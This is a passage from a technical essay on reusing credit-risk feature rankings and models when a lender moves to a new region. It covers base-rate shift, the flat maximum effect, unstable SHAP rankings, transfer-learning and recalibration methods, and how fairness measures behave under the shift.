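The ranking also depends on the limit on wrongly refused repayers, as Li and colleagues show with two normally distributed features. Among repayers, both features have a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 2. Among defaulters, feature 1 has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, while feature 2 has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5. If the lender may wrongly refuse 1% of repayers, feature 1 misses 43.1% of defaulters and feature 2 misses 29.9%. If it may refuse 20%, feature 1 misses 4.9% and feature 2 misses 8.4%. The order changes at a limit of about 7%. For normal features, the order is the same at every limit only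 if the ratio of the two standard deviations is the same for both features, which is somewhat unlikely.

This matters for a lender that moves, because the limit that suits it changes with the base rate. Suppose the lender from the previous section, for which a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, scores people on only one of these two features. With feature 1, its best cut-off refuses 6% of repayers at a base rate of 5%, and 14% at a base rate of 15%. If losses are measured in units of what one repaid loan earns, the lender loses less with feature 2 at the lower base rate (12.6 per 100 applicants, against 13.5 with feature 1) and less with feature 1 at the higher one (22.4, against 26.1 with feature 2). So the best feature in the source region may be second best in the target, even when only the base rate changes and the ranking criterion ignores it. A lender should rank its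 features at the limit it expects to use after the move.

Li and colleagues tested the theorem on urine samples from 139 prostate cancer patients. They made one reduced data set by randomly removing half of the high-risk patients and another by randomly removing half of the low-risk patients, then compared the feature lists from the two. The Neyman-Pearson lists agreed much better than those based on classification error. In their discussion, they suggest that a loan company could use the top features from region A in region B, where far fewer applicants are eligible. They offer no lending data, and deleting patients at random changes only the base rate. The suggestion is sound if the two regions differ only in their base rates, but the theorem assumes this and can't be used to check it.

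### When the relationship itself changes

Under a relationship shift, no criterion guarantees that a feature ranking will carry over, but a ranking can still hold after changes that make a model unusable. Suppose a late payment multiplies the odds of default by 6 in the north and 2 in the south, while a short time in the job multiplies them by 3 in the north and 1.5 in the south. Both northern weights are badly wrong in the south, but late payment still correctly ranks above short time in the job.

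The ranking is most likely to change when a feature is a proxy. In the north, a bank account that receives a monthly salary is a good sign because it indicates steady income. If southern employers pay cash, many people with steady incomes have no such account, and the feature mainly reflects how the employer pays. Income itself may matter just as much in the south. A lender that knows why each feature predicts default can guess which ones will drop in the ranking, and the northern ranking is poor evidence of how well those features predict default in the south.

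With outcomes from both populations, an analyst can check directly whether the importance of features differs between them. Canducci, Abdi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations*, begin with a disease for which one feature is more informative in population A and another in population B. They train many classifiers in each population and record the weight each classifier gives each feature. They then train another classifier to identify the population from those weights alone. The features it relies on are the ones whose importance differs most. They report that this works even when the classes overlap so much that the original classifiers perform poorly.

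Pooling the data from both regions produces a feature ranking that mostly reflects the region with more loans, so it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 60% of southern defaulters and 20% of southern repayers owe money for seed or fertiliser, compared with 20% of both groups in the north. This feature has a ranking accuracy of 0.70 in the south. If the lender pools its 100,000 northern loans with its 600 southern ones, the accuracy falls to 0.503 and the feature drops out of the ranking.

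With 10,000 southern loans, the pooled ranking accuracy of seed debt is still only 0.54. Adding southern loans also lets a feature rank well just because it marks the region. For example, if 80% of southerners and 5% of northerners have income from crops, whether or not they default, that feature can't help rank applicants within either region. Its pooled ranking accuracy is nevertheless 0.546, slightly better than that of seed debt, because southerners default more often. A lender should rank features separately in each region, even if the southern ranking is rough.

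Every criterion so far scores one feature at a time, which ignores overlap between features. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of their own approach and of common practice. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, derives the size of the effect for an idealised case. If d features each have correlation τ with the outcome and correlation ρ with each other, then together they explain a share of the outcome's variance equal to

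dτ² / [1 + (d − 1)ρ]

With τ = 0.5, one feature explains 25% of the variance. Adding a second feature that is uncorrelated with the first brings the total to 50%, but adding one that has a correlation of 0.9 with the first brings it to only 26%. So if "late in the past year" and "late in the past two years" rank first and second when each feature is scored alone, a weaker feature from lower in the ranking would probably add more to the first than the second does. The overlap between features can also differ between regions, so two features that are redundant in the north may both be useful in the south.

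### The flat maximum effect

Even when the northern ranking is a good guide, the lender has to decide how closely to copy the northern weights. Research on linear models, which add up weighted features, suggests that the exact weights matter little, because many different weightings of the same good features predict almost equally well. This is called the flat maximum effect because a graph of accuracy against the weights is nearly flat around its highest point.

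In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) collected studies that compared expert judges with several kinds of weighting. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome for three of them. The random weights had the right signs but random sizes.

| | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
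| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 scores) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois (90 students, 10 measures) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon (111 students, 3 measures) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

Equal weights predicted better than regression in both student groups, which had few cases for estimating weights, but clearly worse among the 861 patients. According to Dawes, estimated weights start to do better at 15 or 20 cases per feature. With a list of 20 features, the lender's 600 southern loans provide 30 cases per feature but only seven or eight defaults per feature, and a default is more informative than another repaid loan. The sample is therefore close to the range where estimating all the weights may make predictions worse.

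Hand gives a short argument for why the maximum is flat. He scales every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and compares two scores, one with equal weights and one with any other non-negative weights, where each set of weights adds up to 1. Neither score can have a standard deviation above 1, so their correlation is at least as large as their covariance. That covariance is a weighted average of the row averages in the table of correlations between features, so it can't be less than the smallest row average. With five features that all have correlations of 0.8 with each other, the two scores must therefore have a correlation of at least 0.84. With 20 unrelated features, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.05, which is too low to be useful.

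Unrelated features can still have a fairly flat maximum if their true weights are not too different. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considers k unrelated features with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaces every weight with 0.5. He gives the average loss as k/96 of the outcome's variance, but his assumptions imply k/48. Even that loss is modest, since with three features the model explains about 75% of the variance instead of 81%.

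Researchers first treated the effect as a nuisance, since it makes it hard to tell a good model from a better one. Lovie and Lovie (1986), in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction*, argued that it is useful, because a lender can choose the cheaper of two systems and lose little, and they used credit scoring as one of their examples. *The flat-maximum effect and generic linear scoring models* (1992) put the idea to work at ten credit unions in the south-eastern United States. The researchers averaged the weights from five credit unions' models into one generic scorecard and tried it on the other five. In every case it performed very close to the credit union's own model. These were lenders of the same kind in one part of one country, so the test says little about a move to a very different population. (A later section describes a comparison for card customers in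 three countries.)

The credit union result complicates the usual lesson because the weights also transferred well. If most sensible weightings are nearly equivalent, borrowed weights are nearly as good as new ones, and so are equal weights. This makes the borrowed features more valuable than the borrowed weights. A lender that borrows a good list of features loses little by using rough weights, but no choice of weights makes up for a missing feature. *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors* reaches a similar conclusion about small, noisy data sets with many candidate predictors, where including all the relevant variables matters more than how they are weighted.

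Hand found a similar pattern over time by comparing a simple linear rule with a more elaborate decision tree on records of personal loans from a large UK bank between 1993 and 1997. The tree was better at first, but its advantage had begun to fade by about the 40,000th customer, because the details it had learned changed sooner than the broad features of the population. The loans ran for 24 months, so the bank could not have used a model built from complete outcomes until about the time the advantage began to fade.

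### Where the flatness ends

The effect depends on each feature having the right sign. Suppose five unrelated features are equally useful in the north, and the lender adds them up with equal weights. If one of them is useless in the south, the old score still has a correlation of 0.89 with the best southern score. If that feature instead predicts in the opposite direction, the correlation drops to 0.60. Both Wainer and Dawes require the signs to be known, and Wainer advises dropping any feature whose direction is in doubt. A lender with data on a few hundred loans in a new region therefore gains more from checking the direction of each borrowed feature than from fine-tuning its weight.

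Equal weights also do badly when one feature is much stronger than the rest. If the best weights are 1 for one feature and 0.1 for each of nine unrelated ones, the equal-weight score has a correlation of only 0.58 with the best score. A borrowed model with one dominant feature has the opposite weakness, because its predictions depend mostly on that feature keeping its meaning in the new population.

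How flat the maximum looks depends partly on the measure. On ten public data sets, Hand found that a simple linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best known method's improvement over always guessing the largest class. But on an image segmentation set, the linear method achieved 91% of that improvement while its error rate was 8.3%, nearly six times the best method's 1.4%.

Stine, in a *Comment* on the paper, sympathises with its conclusion but points out that the argument relies on an idealised case of equally correlated predictors and on selected data sets. Friedman (2006), also in a *Comment*, explains the flatness differently. A flexible method can estimate complicated probabilities better without lowering the error rate much, because the error rate depends only on which side of the cut-off each person falls. The improvement may matter little to a lender that only accepts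 or refuses applicants. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would benefit from better probabilities, and would have to calibrate an equal-weight score before using it, because such a score is not a probability.

Similar accuracy does not mean similar decisions either. Suppose a lender could use either of two normally distributed scores, with a correlation of 0.95, to refuse the riskiest 200 of 1,000 applicants. The lender might notice little difference between the scores, but about 35 of the people refused under one would be accepted under the other.

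### Rankings that change within one population

The northern ranking may be unstable even in the north. Many lenders now rank features by their importance in a fitted model, often with SHAP, a method that splits a prediction into contributions from each feature. Unlike criteria that score features one at a time, this ranking accounts for overlap between them. But different models can fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) notes that the usual importance measures describe only the model they come from.

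Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking can be true to each model, stay the same when the lender retrains, and rank every feature without ties. Two equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so a ranking that never changes is wrong about one of the models unless it calls the features tied. In their credit example, annual income and the ratio of debt to income may each rank higher about half the time when the lender retrains with a new random seed. They found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging the importance values over at least 25 models brings the rate of reversals below 1%, but requires reporting ties.

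In boosted trees, a type of model that builds many small decision trees one after another, the reordering comes partly from the training process. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), when two features are related, whichever one the model happens to use first accounts for most of the signal they share, leaving little for the other to explain in later trees.

The top of a ranking is usually steadier than the middle. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 boosted-tree models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, using the same settings but different random seeds. All the models had a ranking accuracy of about 0.78. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month ranked second in 93. But one indicator, the use of revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from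 15th to 61st of 79. A lender that borrowed the top 30 features from a single model would be choosing some of them largely by chance.

Changing the type of model can change even the highest-ranked features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) compared six models that predict whether a shipment goes by air. Their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other, but the average overlap between two models' top-five lists was only 0.44, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists with three features in common would score about the same. The correlations between the full rankings were high, at 0.83 to 0.98, but mainly because the models agreed on the many features that hardly matter. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also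 found that neural networks with matching predictions can have different explanations.

Which features are in the top group seems to be more reliable than their order within it. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from the 10,000 best. The full orders agreed well on only five data sets, while the top-five lists agreed well on 19. On one data set, the full orders were practically unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.02), yet the top-five lists had an overlap of 0.8.

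A lender comparing regions can use this instability as a baseline. A drop in late payment's rank from third in the north to ninth in the south is evidence of a relationship shift only if it is larger than the differences between rankings from repeated northern samples of 600 loans. Many apparent changes would probably fail this test.

It also affects which features the lender should use in the south. Income and the debt ratio may be interchangeable in the north, so a northern model can drop either one without losing accuracy. If southern farmers' incomes are hard to measure but their debts are on record, only the debt ratio will be useful there, and whether it is on the borrowed list may have depended on a random seed. The list should therefore group closely related features, and the lender should choose among them using southern data, for instance through the penalised refitting described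 in the next section.

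## Building the new classifier from a borrowed ranking

The lender could also ignore the northern list and rank every feature on its own southern loans. But those loans include few defaults, so the ranking would be noisy, and a borrowed one is often better even if it is slightly wrong.

Suppose a lender has 500 finished loans in a new region, and 50 of them ended in default. If a feature's true ranking accuracy there is 0.70, the estimate from these loans has a standard error of about 0.043, so it usually falls between 0.62 and 0.78. Estimates for useless features vary just as much. Of 200 features with no relation to default, about ten would look usable because their estimated ranking accuracy would be above 0.58 or below 0.42 by chance.

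An estimate from 100,000 northern loans has a standard error of only 0.003, but it describes the wrong population, so it has an unknown bias that more northern data won't reduce. Local loans give an unbiased but noisy estimate, whose standard error halves each time the number of loans quadruples.

The table compares two unrelated features whose ranking accuracies in the new region are 0.70 and 0.67. It assumes each feature's northern figure differs from its local one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.03. The last column averages the northern and local figures, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

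| Local defaults (loans) | Standard error | Local order correct | Borrowed order correct | Averaged order correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (500) | 0.043 | 69% | 76% | 81% |
| 100 (1,000) | 0.030 | 76% | 76% | 84% |
| 200 (2,000) | 0.021 | 84% | 76% | 89% |
| 500 (5,000) | 0.014 | 94% | 76% | 96% |

The local ranking becomes as good as the borrowed one at about 100 defaults and is better after that. That point depends heavily on how much the regions differ. If the typical difference were 0.01 instead of 0.03, the borrowed ranking would stay better until about 900 defaults, and if it were 0.06, the local ranking would be better from about 25. A lender seldom knows the typical difference, but some mixture of the two sources is usually a better choice than either alone. The methods below mix them in different proportions, starting with those that need the fewest southern outcomes.

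### Correcting the intercept and the slope

To correct the intercept, the lender runs the northern model on every finished southern loan and records the log odds it predicts, L. It then fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + L

to the southern outcomes, with a as the only unknown. Statisticians call L an offset, because its weight stays fixed at 1. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, recommends this version when researchers suspect that the outcome rate differs. Unlike the odds correction, this method uses individual outcomes, so it gets the average prediction right whatever caused the error. With 600 finished southern loans, a has a standard error of about 0.1, so sampling error alone could put a corrected risk of 25% anywhere from 21% to 29%.

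The next step adds a slope, b:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bL

A slope below 1 means the northern weights are too large for the south. This often happens when the original model overfitted, meaning it learned chance patterns in its own data.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows these steps for a model of success in fertility treatment. The slope was about 0.74, so the weight for one type of treatment fell from 0.216 to 0.161. When the researchers re-estimated every weight separately, that weight fell to −0.006 and the weight for male infertility changed from −0.101 to 0.051. A single slope could not have made either change. But weights this close to zero can change sign by chance, so a reversal like this is weak evidence for a lender with few defaults.

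Updating these two numbers can achieve most of the available improvement. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* took a model for early pregnancies of unknown location to a new place and measured its Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The score was 0.286 for the original model, 0.278 with a new intercept and 0.267 with a new slope as well. Re-estimating all the weights lowered it only to 0.266, and adding more flexible curves and a hormone measurement lowered it to 0.262. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* likewise found that full refitting never beat recalibration and often needed substantially more data to match it.

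Both results come from medicine, where a predictor such as a hormone level probably means the same thing from region to region more reliably than a late payment does. Neither correction would be enough for the harvest region.

### Estimating only the differences

Most northern weights might be nearly right in the harvest region, with only a few badly wrong. The lender could then correct just those few, except that it doesn't know which ones they are. One solution is to write each southern weight as

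southern weight = northern weight + δ

and assume that δ is zero for most features. Statisticians call such a set of differences sparse.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups*, use this idea to build a model for a small subgroup of patients with help from a large one. Applied to the lender, the central steps are:

1. Estimate the northern weights and set the very small ones to zero.
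2. Estimate all the southern weights from southern data alone, without shrinking them towards zero.
3. Subtract the northern weight from the southern estimate for each feature.
4. If the difference is below a threshold, keep the northern weight. Otherwise use the southern estimate.

In the invented example below, the southern estimates have standard errors of about 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Feature | Northern weight | Southern estimate | Difference | Weight used |
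|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 1.8 | 0.2 | −1.6 | 0.2 |
| Short time in job | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Loan from another lender | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Debt for seed or fertiliser | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The method replaces the weight for late payments and adds seed debt, which the northern model left out. It treats the other two differences as noise.

The patients with known outcomes in Zhou and colleagues' study come from an earlier sample than the patients whose risk they want to predict, so they correct each subgroup for the change in its mix of patients before comparing the subgroups. They combine one correction that reweights the earlier cases with another that fills in the missing outcomes, and the result is valid if the model behind either correction is right. They assume that covariate shift is the only change within each subgroup.

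Borrowing helps if the northern and southern models differ in the weights of fewer features than the southern model uses. If 20 features matter in the south and only two have different weights in the north, the error in the estimated differences is roughly √(2/20), or 32%, of the error from estimating the southern model from scratch. The northern weights add some error, which is small if the north has many more loans. If the northern model relies on many features that are irrelevant in the south, 40 weights might differ. The ratio is then √(40/20), or 1.4, and the lender would do better to estimate the southern model from scratch. These ratios come from large-sample theory and ignore constants, so they are only a rough guide.

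Many small differences can also add up. *Transfer Learning under High-dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2021) allows every weight to differ but assumes that the differences are small in total. For linear regression, according to *Residual Importance Weighted Transfer Learning For High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), borrowing improves the model when this total is far below s√(log p / n), where s is the number of features that matter, p the number of candidates and n the number of local cases. With 20 relevant features, 300 candidates and 600 cases, this limit is about 2. Twenty weights each wrong by 0.1 would reach it.

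Since no lender knows the differences in advance, Zhou and colleagues add a safeguard. They split the minority data in half and use one half to produce two sets of weights, one with borrowing and one without. They give more influence in the final model to whichever set is closer to the raw estimates from the other half. Then they swap the halves and average the results.

They tested the method on type 2 diabetes with records from Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. Reviewers had determined who had the disease among 375 white patients but only 77 others, and the model had 272 genetic and demographic variables. On 47 minority patients kept for testing, the method reached a ranking accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the best alternative in the main comparison. With so few patients, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the gap could be due to chance. The methods without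 borrowing also handled the change in patient mix differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of borrowing.

### A separate penalty for each feature

A lender that has a northern ranking but no reliable northern weights can use the ranking to decide how much local evidence to demand for each feature. The usual tool is the lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for every unit of weight. Features that improve the fit too little to justify their penalty get a weight of zero. An ordinary lasso penalises all features at the same rate λ, but the rate can also vary by feature:

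minimise [misfit on local data + Σ λⱼ × |weight of feature j|]

Li, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer learning in genome-wide association studies with knockoffs*, set the rates as follows, in the simpler of the two versions they describe:

λⱼ = (1 − γ)λ + γφⱼ, where φⱼ = 1 / (0.05 + |source weight of feature j|)

A feature with a source weight of 0.5 has a φ of 1.8, while one with a source weight of zero has a φ of 20. The second feature can still enter the model, but only if the local evidence for it is much stronger. Cross-validation sets λ and γ by repeatedly fitting the model on part of the target data and testing it on the rest. If the source doesn't help, γ should come out near zero, and the method becomes an ordinary local lasso.

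A lender with only a ranked list could increase φ with a feature's position on the list. Features that the list groups as closely related, such as income and the debt ratio, should get the same φ.

### The same problem in genetics

Li, Ren and colleagues designed this method for genetics, which has the same problem. Most studies of which genetic variants influence a trait have used people of European descent, and risk scores built from them predict less well in other groups. One reason is that a study often detects a marker near the variant responsible, and the two may occur together less often in another population. A salary account used as a stand-in for steady income has the same weakness.

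The data came from the UK Biobank, a British health study. The source group was 429,934 people who described themselves as British. The target groups were 28,994 other Europeans, 7,635 people in an African group, 7,628 in an Indian group and 3,284 in an Asian group. To limit false findings, the researchers gave every variant a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same correlations with other variants but no link to the trait. An irrelevant variant is equally likely to get a larger or smaller weight than its copy, so the number of copies that outweigh their originals by a wide margin indicates how many of the apparent discoveries are false. The researchers set the margin to keep the false share at about 10%.

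The table shows how many regions of the genome were linked to platelet count, a blood measurement, in searches using blocks of about 425,000 and 20,000 DNA letters.

| Target group | Large blocks, local data only | Large blocks, with borrowed penalties | Small blocks, local data only | Small blocks, with borrowed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other European | 76 | 320 | 27 | 55 |
| Indian | 22 | 63 | 6 | 9 |
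| African | 10 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Asian | 0 | 12 | 4 | 1 |

Across six block sizes and four groups, borrowing increased the number of discoveries in 20 of 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and reduced it in two. Both reductions were in the Asian group, the smallest of the four. The version of the procedure used here has no formal guarantee against false findings when discoveries are very few, so the lowest counts are the least reliable.

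In a simulation with known answers, the researchers varied how many relevant variables the source and target shared. Even when they shared none, the borrowed penalties did not seem to reduce the number of true findings. Pooling all the data led to many false findings because it picked up variables that mattered only in the source.

The genetic results support using a source ranking to guide a local search, but they measure the number of discoveries, not how well a risk score predicts. Geneticists also have good reason to expect similar rankings, because the underlying biology is the same in all humans. Lenders have less reason to expect them, because wage systems, harvests and credit bureaus differ between regions.

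### Refitting the top features

The simplest method, an ordinary refit of the top features from the northern list, needs the most southern data.

*External validation of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index*, a plan for updating a surgical risk score, cites guidance of at least ten outcome events for each number the model estimates, and notes that some overfitting may remain with fewer than 20 events per number. For a lender, the events are defaults, so a model with 20 features and an intercept would need 210 to 420 defaults. With 150 southern defaults, the lender can use the top six to 14 features in the northern ranking.

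The lender needs fewer defaults when the features predict strongly. *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* used a formula that accounts for predictive strength and calculated that 31 deaths were enough to update one model with ten predictors. Credit features are usually weaker, so the lender shouldn't count on so few being enough. If it has too few defaults even for a short list, it can give the features equal weights, and the flat maximum effect suggests that it would lose little accuracy.

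Closed testing can help to choose between the original model, a new intercept, a new slope and a complete refit. As *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* explains, the procedure compares the updated versions with the original in a series of statistical tests, and selects the complete refit only if there is enough evidence that the weights have changed. It can still select a refit that improves predictions too little to be worthwhile. In the pregnancy study, it selected refitting in both data sets, although refitting improved the Brier score by only 0.001 over a new intercept and slope.

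Adding features also means testing the model again on separate data, because a model with new predictors is close to a new model. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* adjusted only the intercept and slope for this reason.

### Negative transfer

Negative transfer is borrowing that does worse than using local data alone. To detect it, the lender builds one model using information from the north and another from southern loans only, then compares them on southern loans used to build neither. Comparing the first model with the uncorrected northern model is not enough, because it can do better than that model and still do worse than the local one. The local model must also be well built, because almost any borrowing would look good against an overfitted model with 20 features.

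The test needs a lot of data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 defaulters and 100 repayers, but *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 of each can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. The southern lender has only 150 defaults for both building and testing, so it would have to use cross-validation and might still miss a small loss.

Lin and Li (2026), in *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation*, give a formal guarantee that if the lender includes the local model among the candidates and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out data, the chosen model can be worse than the local model only by a limited margin. But with 300 held-out loans, two candidates and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of 0.17 in Brier score. Assigning everyone the same 25% risk has a Brier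 score of only 0.19, so the guarantee is practically useless at this sample size. Comparing the candidates on held-out data is still worthwhile, because any actual shortfall will usually be far smaller than the margin.

### From card debt to small businesses

Suryanto, Mahidadia and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Risk Modeling Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, tested transfer learning between two kinds of loan. Four of the five authors worked for Rich Data Corporation, a vendor of lending technology. The team first tried the approach on a client's confidential data, then repeated it on LendingClub's public records so that they could publish the results. The source loans were for paying off credit cards and consolidating debt, and the target loans were for small businesses. The largest samples had 100,000 source loans, of which 21% were bad, and 13,794 target loans, of which 30%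 were bad.

They trained a neural network with 16 input features on the source loans, then retrained some of its layers on the target loans. They varied the number of retrained layers to produce versions ranging from source only to target only. They measured performance by the Gini coefficient, which is twice the ranking accuracy, minus 1.

With the smallest target sample, the best borrowed network had a Gini of 0.301, which was 10.7% better than the local network. This raised ranking accuracy from about 0.64 to 0.65. The advantage fell to 4.7% and then 1.8% as the samples grew. With the full target sample, the local network was best, with a Gini of 0.351. This is negative transfer by the definition above, a subject the paper leaves for future work.

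The pattern is consistent with a trade-off between bias and noise, but the experiment doesn't isolate that trade-off. The larger samples covered more years, so the loans themselves changed as well as their number. The researchers also chose the best of several borrowed networks using the same test results they reported. This favours borrowing, which matters when the differences are this small.

They also found that interest cover, which they derived partly from income, contributed little to the local small-business model but was the most important feature in the borrowed one. A lender that takes its feature ranking from a partly borrowed model may therefore get a different order from the one in its target population. Rescaling all the source features to resemble the target's lowered the ranking accuracy by 0.123, probably because it erased real differences in borrowers' credit grades. Rescaling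 only two features with large differences raised it by 0.0018.

In *Transfer Learning for Credit Recovery Rates*, Gerling, Peng and colleagues are studying the related question of how much a bank recovers after a default. In their preliminary simulations, even minor changes in the features could undermine the value of transfer learning.

### Models trained on other tables

The lender can also use a tabular foundation model, a recent kind of large neural network already trained on many data tables, often artificial ones. The lender gives it the southern loans with their outcomes, and it predicts the risk of new applicants without estimating any new weights.

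*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with standard methods on samples from nine large credit data sets. With 750 loans, the two best foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had average ranking accuracies of 0.700 and 0.693. CatBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, reached 0.677 and logistic regression 0.673. With 30,000 loans, the foundation models' lead over CatBoost shrank to less than 0.01. The small samples came from large portfolios, so they may not represent small or new lenders.

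The models still need recalibration. TabPFN-3 underestimated the default rate in all 14 data sets of the main comparison, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender that sets interest rates from these scores should at least correct the intercept.

These models seem to carry over a general ability to find patterns in tables, since the earlier tables need not have anything to do with loans. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a model trained on a single table about colleges came close to a random forest, a standard tree-based method, on two collections of unrelated problems. This differs from borrowing a northern ranking, and it makes the local model a stronger competitor. There is less evidence for transfer between real populations. *Generalized Context in Cross Attention for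 Transfer Learning of Disjoint Tabular Data* (2026) points out that many earlier studies used two parts of the same table as source and target, which is an easier test than moving to a new region.

The lender can also give a foundation model northern loans, and Lin and Li tested how best to do this. In their basic method, the model learns from the source, predicts the target cases, then learns from its errors on those cases to correct its predictions. In a simulation with 150 target cases and a fairly uniform source, this cut the error from 0.59 to 0.27. When half of the source came from a very different population, the same method raised the error from 0.98 to 1.70. Choosing source cases that resembled the target and agreed with its outcomes reduced the error to 0.65.

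They found a similar contrast in a US health survey, with 100 local cases from each of six age and sex groups. Among younger men and women, a local model predicted diabetes better than one that borrowed at random from the other groups, but borrowing helped among older men. A lender with both wage earners and farmers in its northern records should therefore test each group separately as a source for the south before combining them.

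## Which fairness properties survive the move

A lender that tests its model separately on wage earners and farmers can also check whether the model treats the two groups fairly. Three measures are common. Equalized odds holds if the lender refuses the same share of defaulters in both groups, and the same share of repayers in both groups. Demographic parity holds if it refuses the same share of all applicants in both groups. Predictive parity holds if refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate in both groups.

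Suppose the late-payment rule refuses 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers among both wage earners and farmers. In the north, 10% of each group default. In the south, 10% of wage earners and 30% of farmers default.

| | Base rate | Defaulters refused | Repayers refused | All applicants refused | Share of the refused who would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, both groups | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
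| South, wage earners | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| South, farmers | 30% | 60% | 20% | 32% | 56% |

The rule meets all three measures in the north but only equalized odds in the south. Asiaee and Aryan prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that this pattern is general. They assume a base-rate shift within each group, though its size may differ between groups. The reason is clear from the formula for the share of applicants flagged, rearranged:

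refusal rate = false positive rate + base rate × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Under this shift the true and false positive rates stay the same, so equalized odds carries over. The refusal rate changes with the base rate. The farmers' base rate rises by 20 percentage points, and the gap between their true and false positive rates is 0.4, so their refusal rate rises by 8 points. Predictive parity also depends on the base rate, because the odds that a refused applicant would have defaulted are the base-rate odds times the ratio of the true to the false positive rate.

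Demographic parity still survives if the change in base rate times the gap between the true and false positive rates is the same for both groups. A useless rule meets this condition because its gap is zero in both groups. If the gap is nonzero and the same for both groups, their base rates must change by the same number of percentage points, so doubling both base rates preserves parity only if they started out equal. Predictive parity survives if the base-rate odds of both groups grow by the same factor. Either case would be a coincidence that a lender shouldn't expect.

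The guarantee for equalized odds applies only to a fixed rule. A lender that corrects its scores but keeps a 10% cut-off is using a new rule, which may not have equal error rates. The guarantee also fails under a relationship shift.

### Equal refusal rates without outcomes

For lenders that want demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction that needs only applications from the target population:

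1. Estimate each group's base rate in the target, using expectation-maximisation or the confusion-matrix method.
2. Correct the scores in each group with that group's own k.
3. For a range of possible refusal rates, find the cut-off in each group that produces that rate.
4. Choose the refusal rate with the lowest estimated error.

One test used artificial data in which two groups with base rates of 30% and 50% swapped rates. Without any adjustment, the groups' flag rates differed by 10.6 percentage points. The method reduced this difference to 2.0 points and lowered accuracy from 82.7% to 81.0%. Equalising the flag rates without recalibrating the scores did almost as well, leaving a difference of 2.3 points. This makes sense because recalibration doesn't change the order of people within a group, so it helps only in choosing the flag rate.

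The improvement made the other two measures worse. The equalized odds gap, the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates, rose from 0.03 to about 0.15. The predictive parity gap rose from 14 to 23 percentage points.

When predicting high income from US census records, the method reduced the gap between men's and women's flag rates from 18.9 percentage points to 1.3, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. Asiaee and Aryan had resampled these records to make their assumption true, and none of their tests used lending data. They found that the method needs about 500 target applications per group to keep the gap below five points.

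### The two regions as the groups

The same measures can compare applicants across the two regions. The earlier lender has a base rate of 5% in the source region and 15% in the target. It combines each applicant's features into a single number, which is normally distributed among both repayers and defaulters but averages one standard deviation higher among defaulters. The ranking accuracy is 0.76 in both regions. The lender corrects its scores for each region's base rate, so they are calibrated, and refuses anyone with a risk above 10%.

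In the source region, the lender refuses people whose features are at least 2.1 times as typical of defaulters as of repayers, and this includes 11% of repayers. In the target region, the threshold is only 0.63, so the lender can refuse someone whose features are up to 1.6 times as typical of repayers as of defaulters. It refuses 49% of repayers there.

Under a base-rate shift, a lender using the uncorrected model and its old cut-off would refuse 11% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both regions, which satisfies equalized odds. The lender needs to correct the scores to avoid losing money, but the correction breaks equalized odds.

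Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why such conflicts are unavoidable. If precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, then

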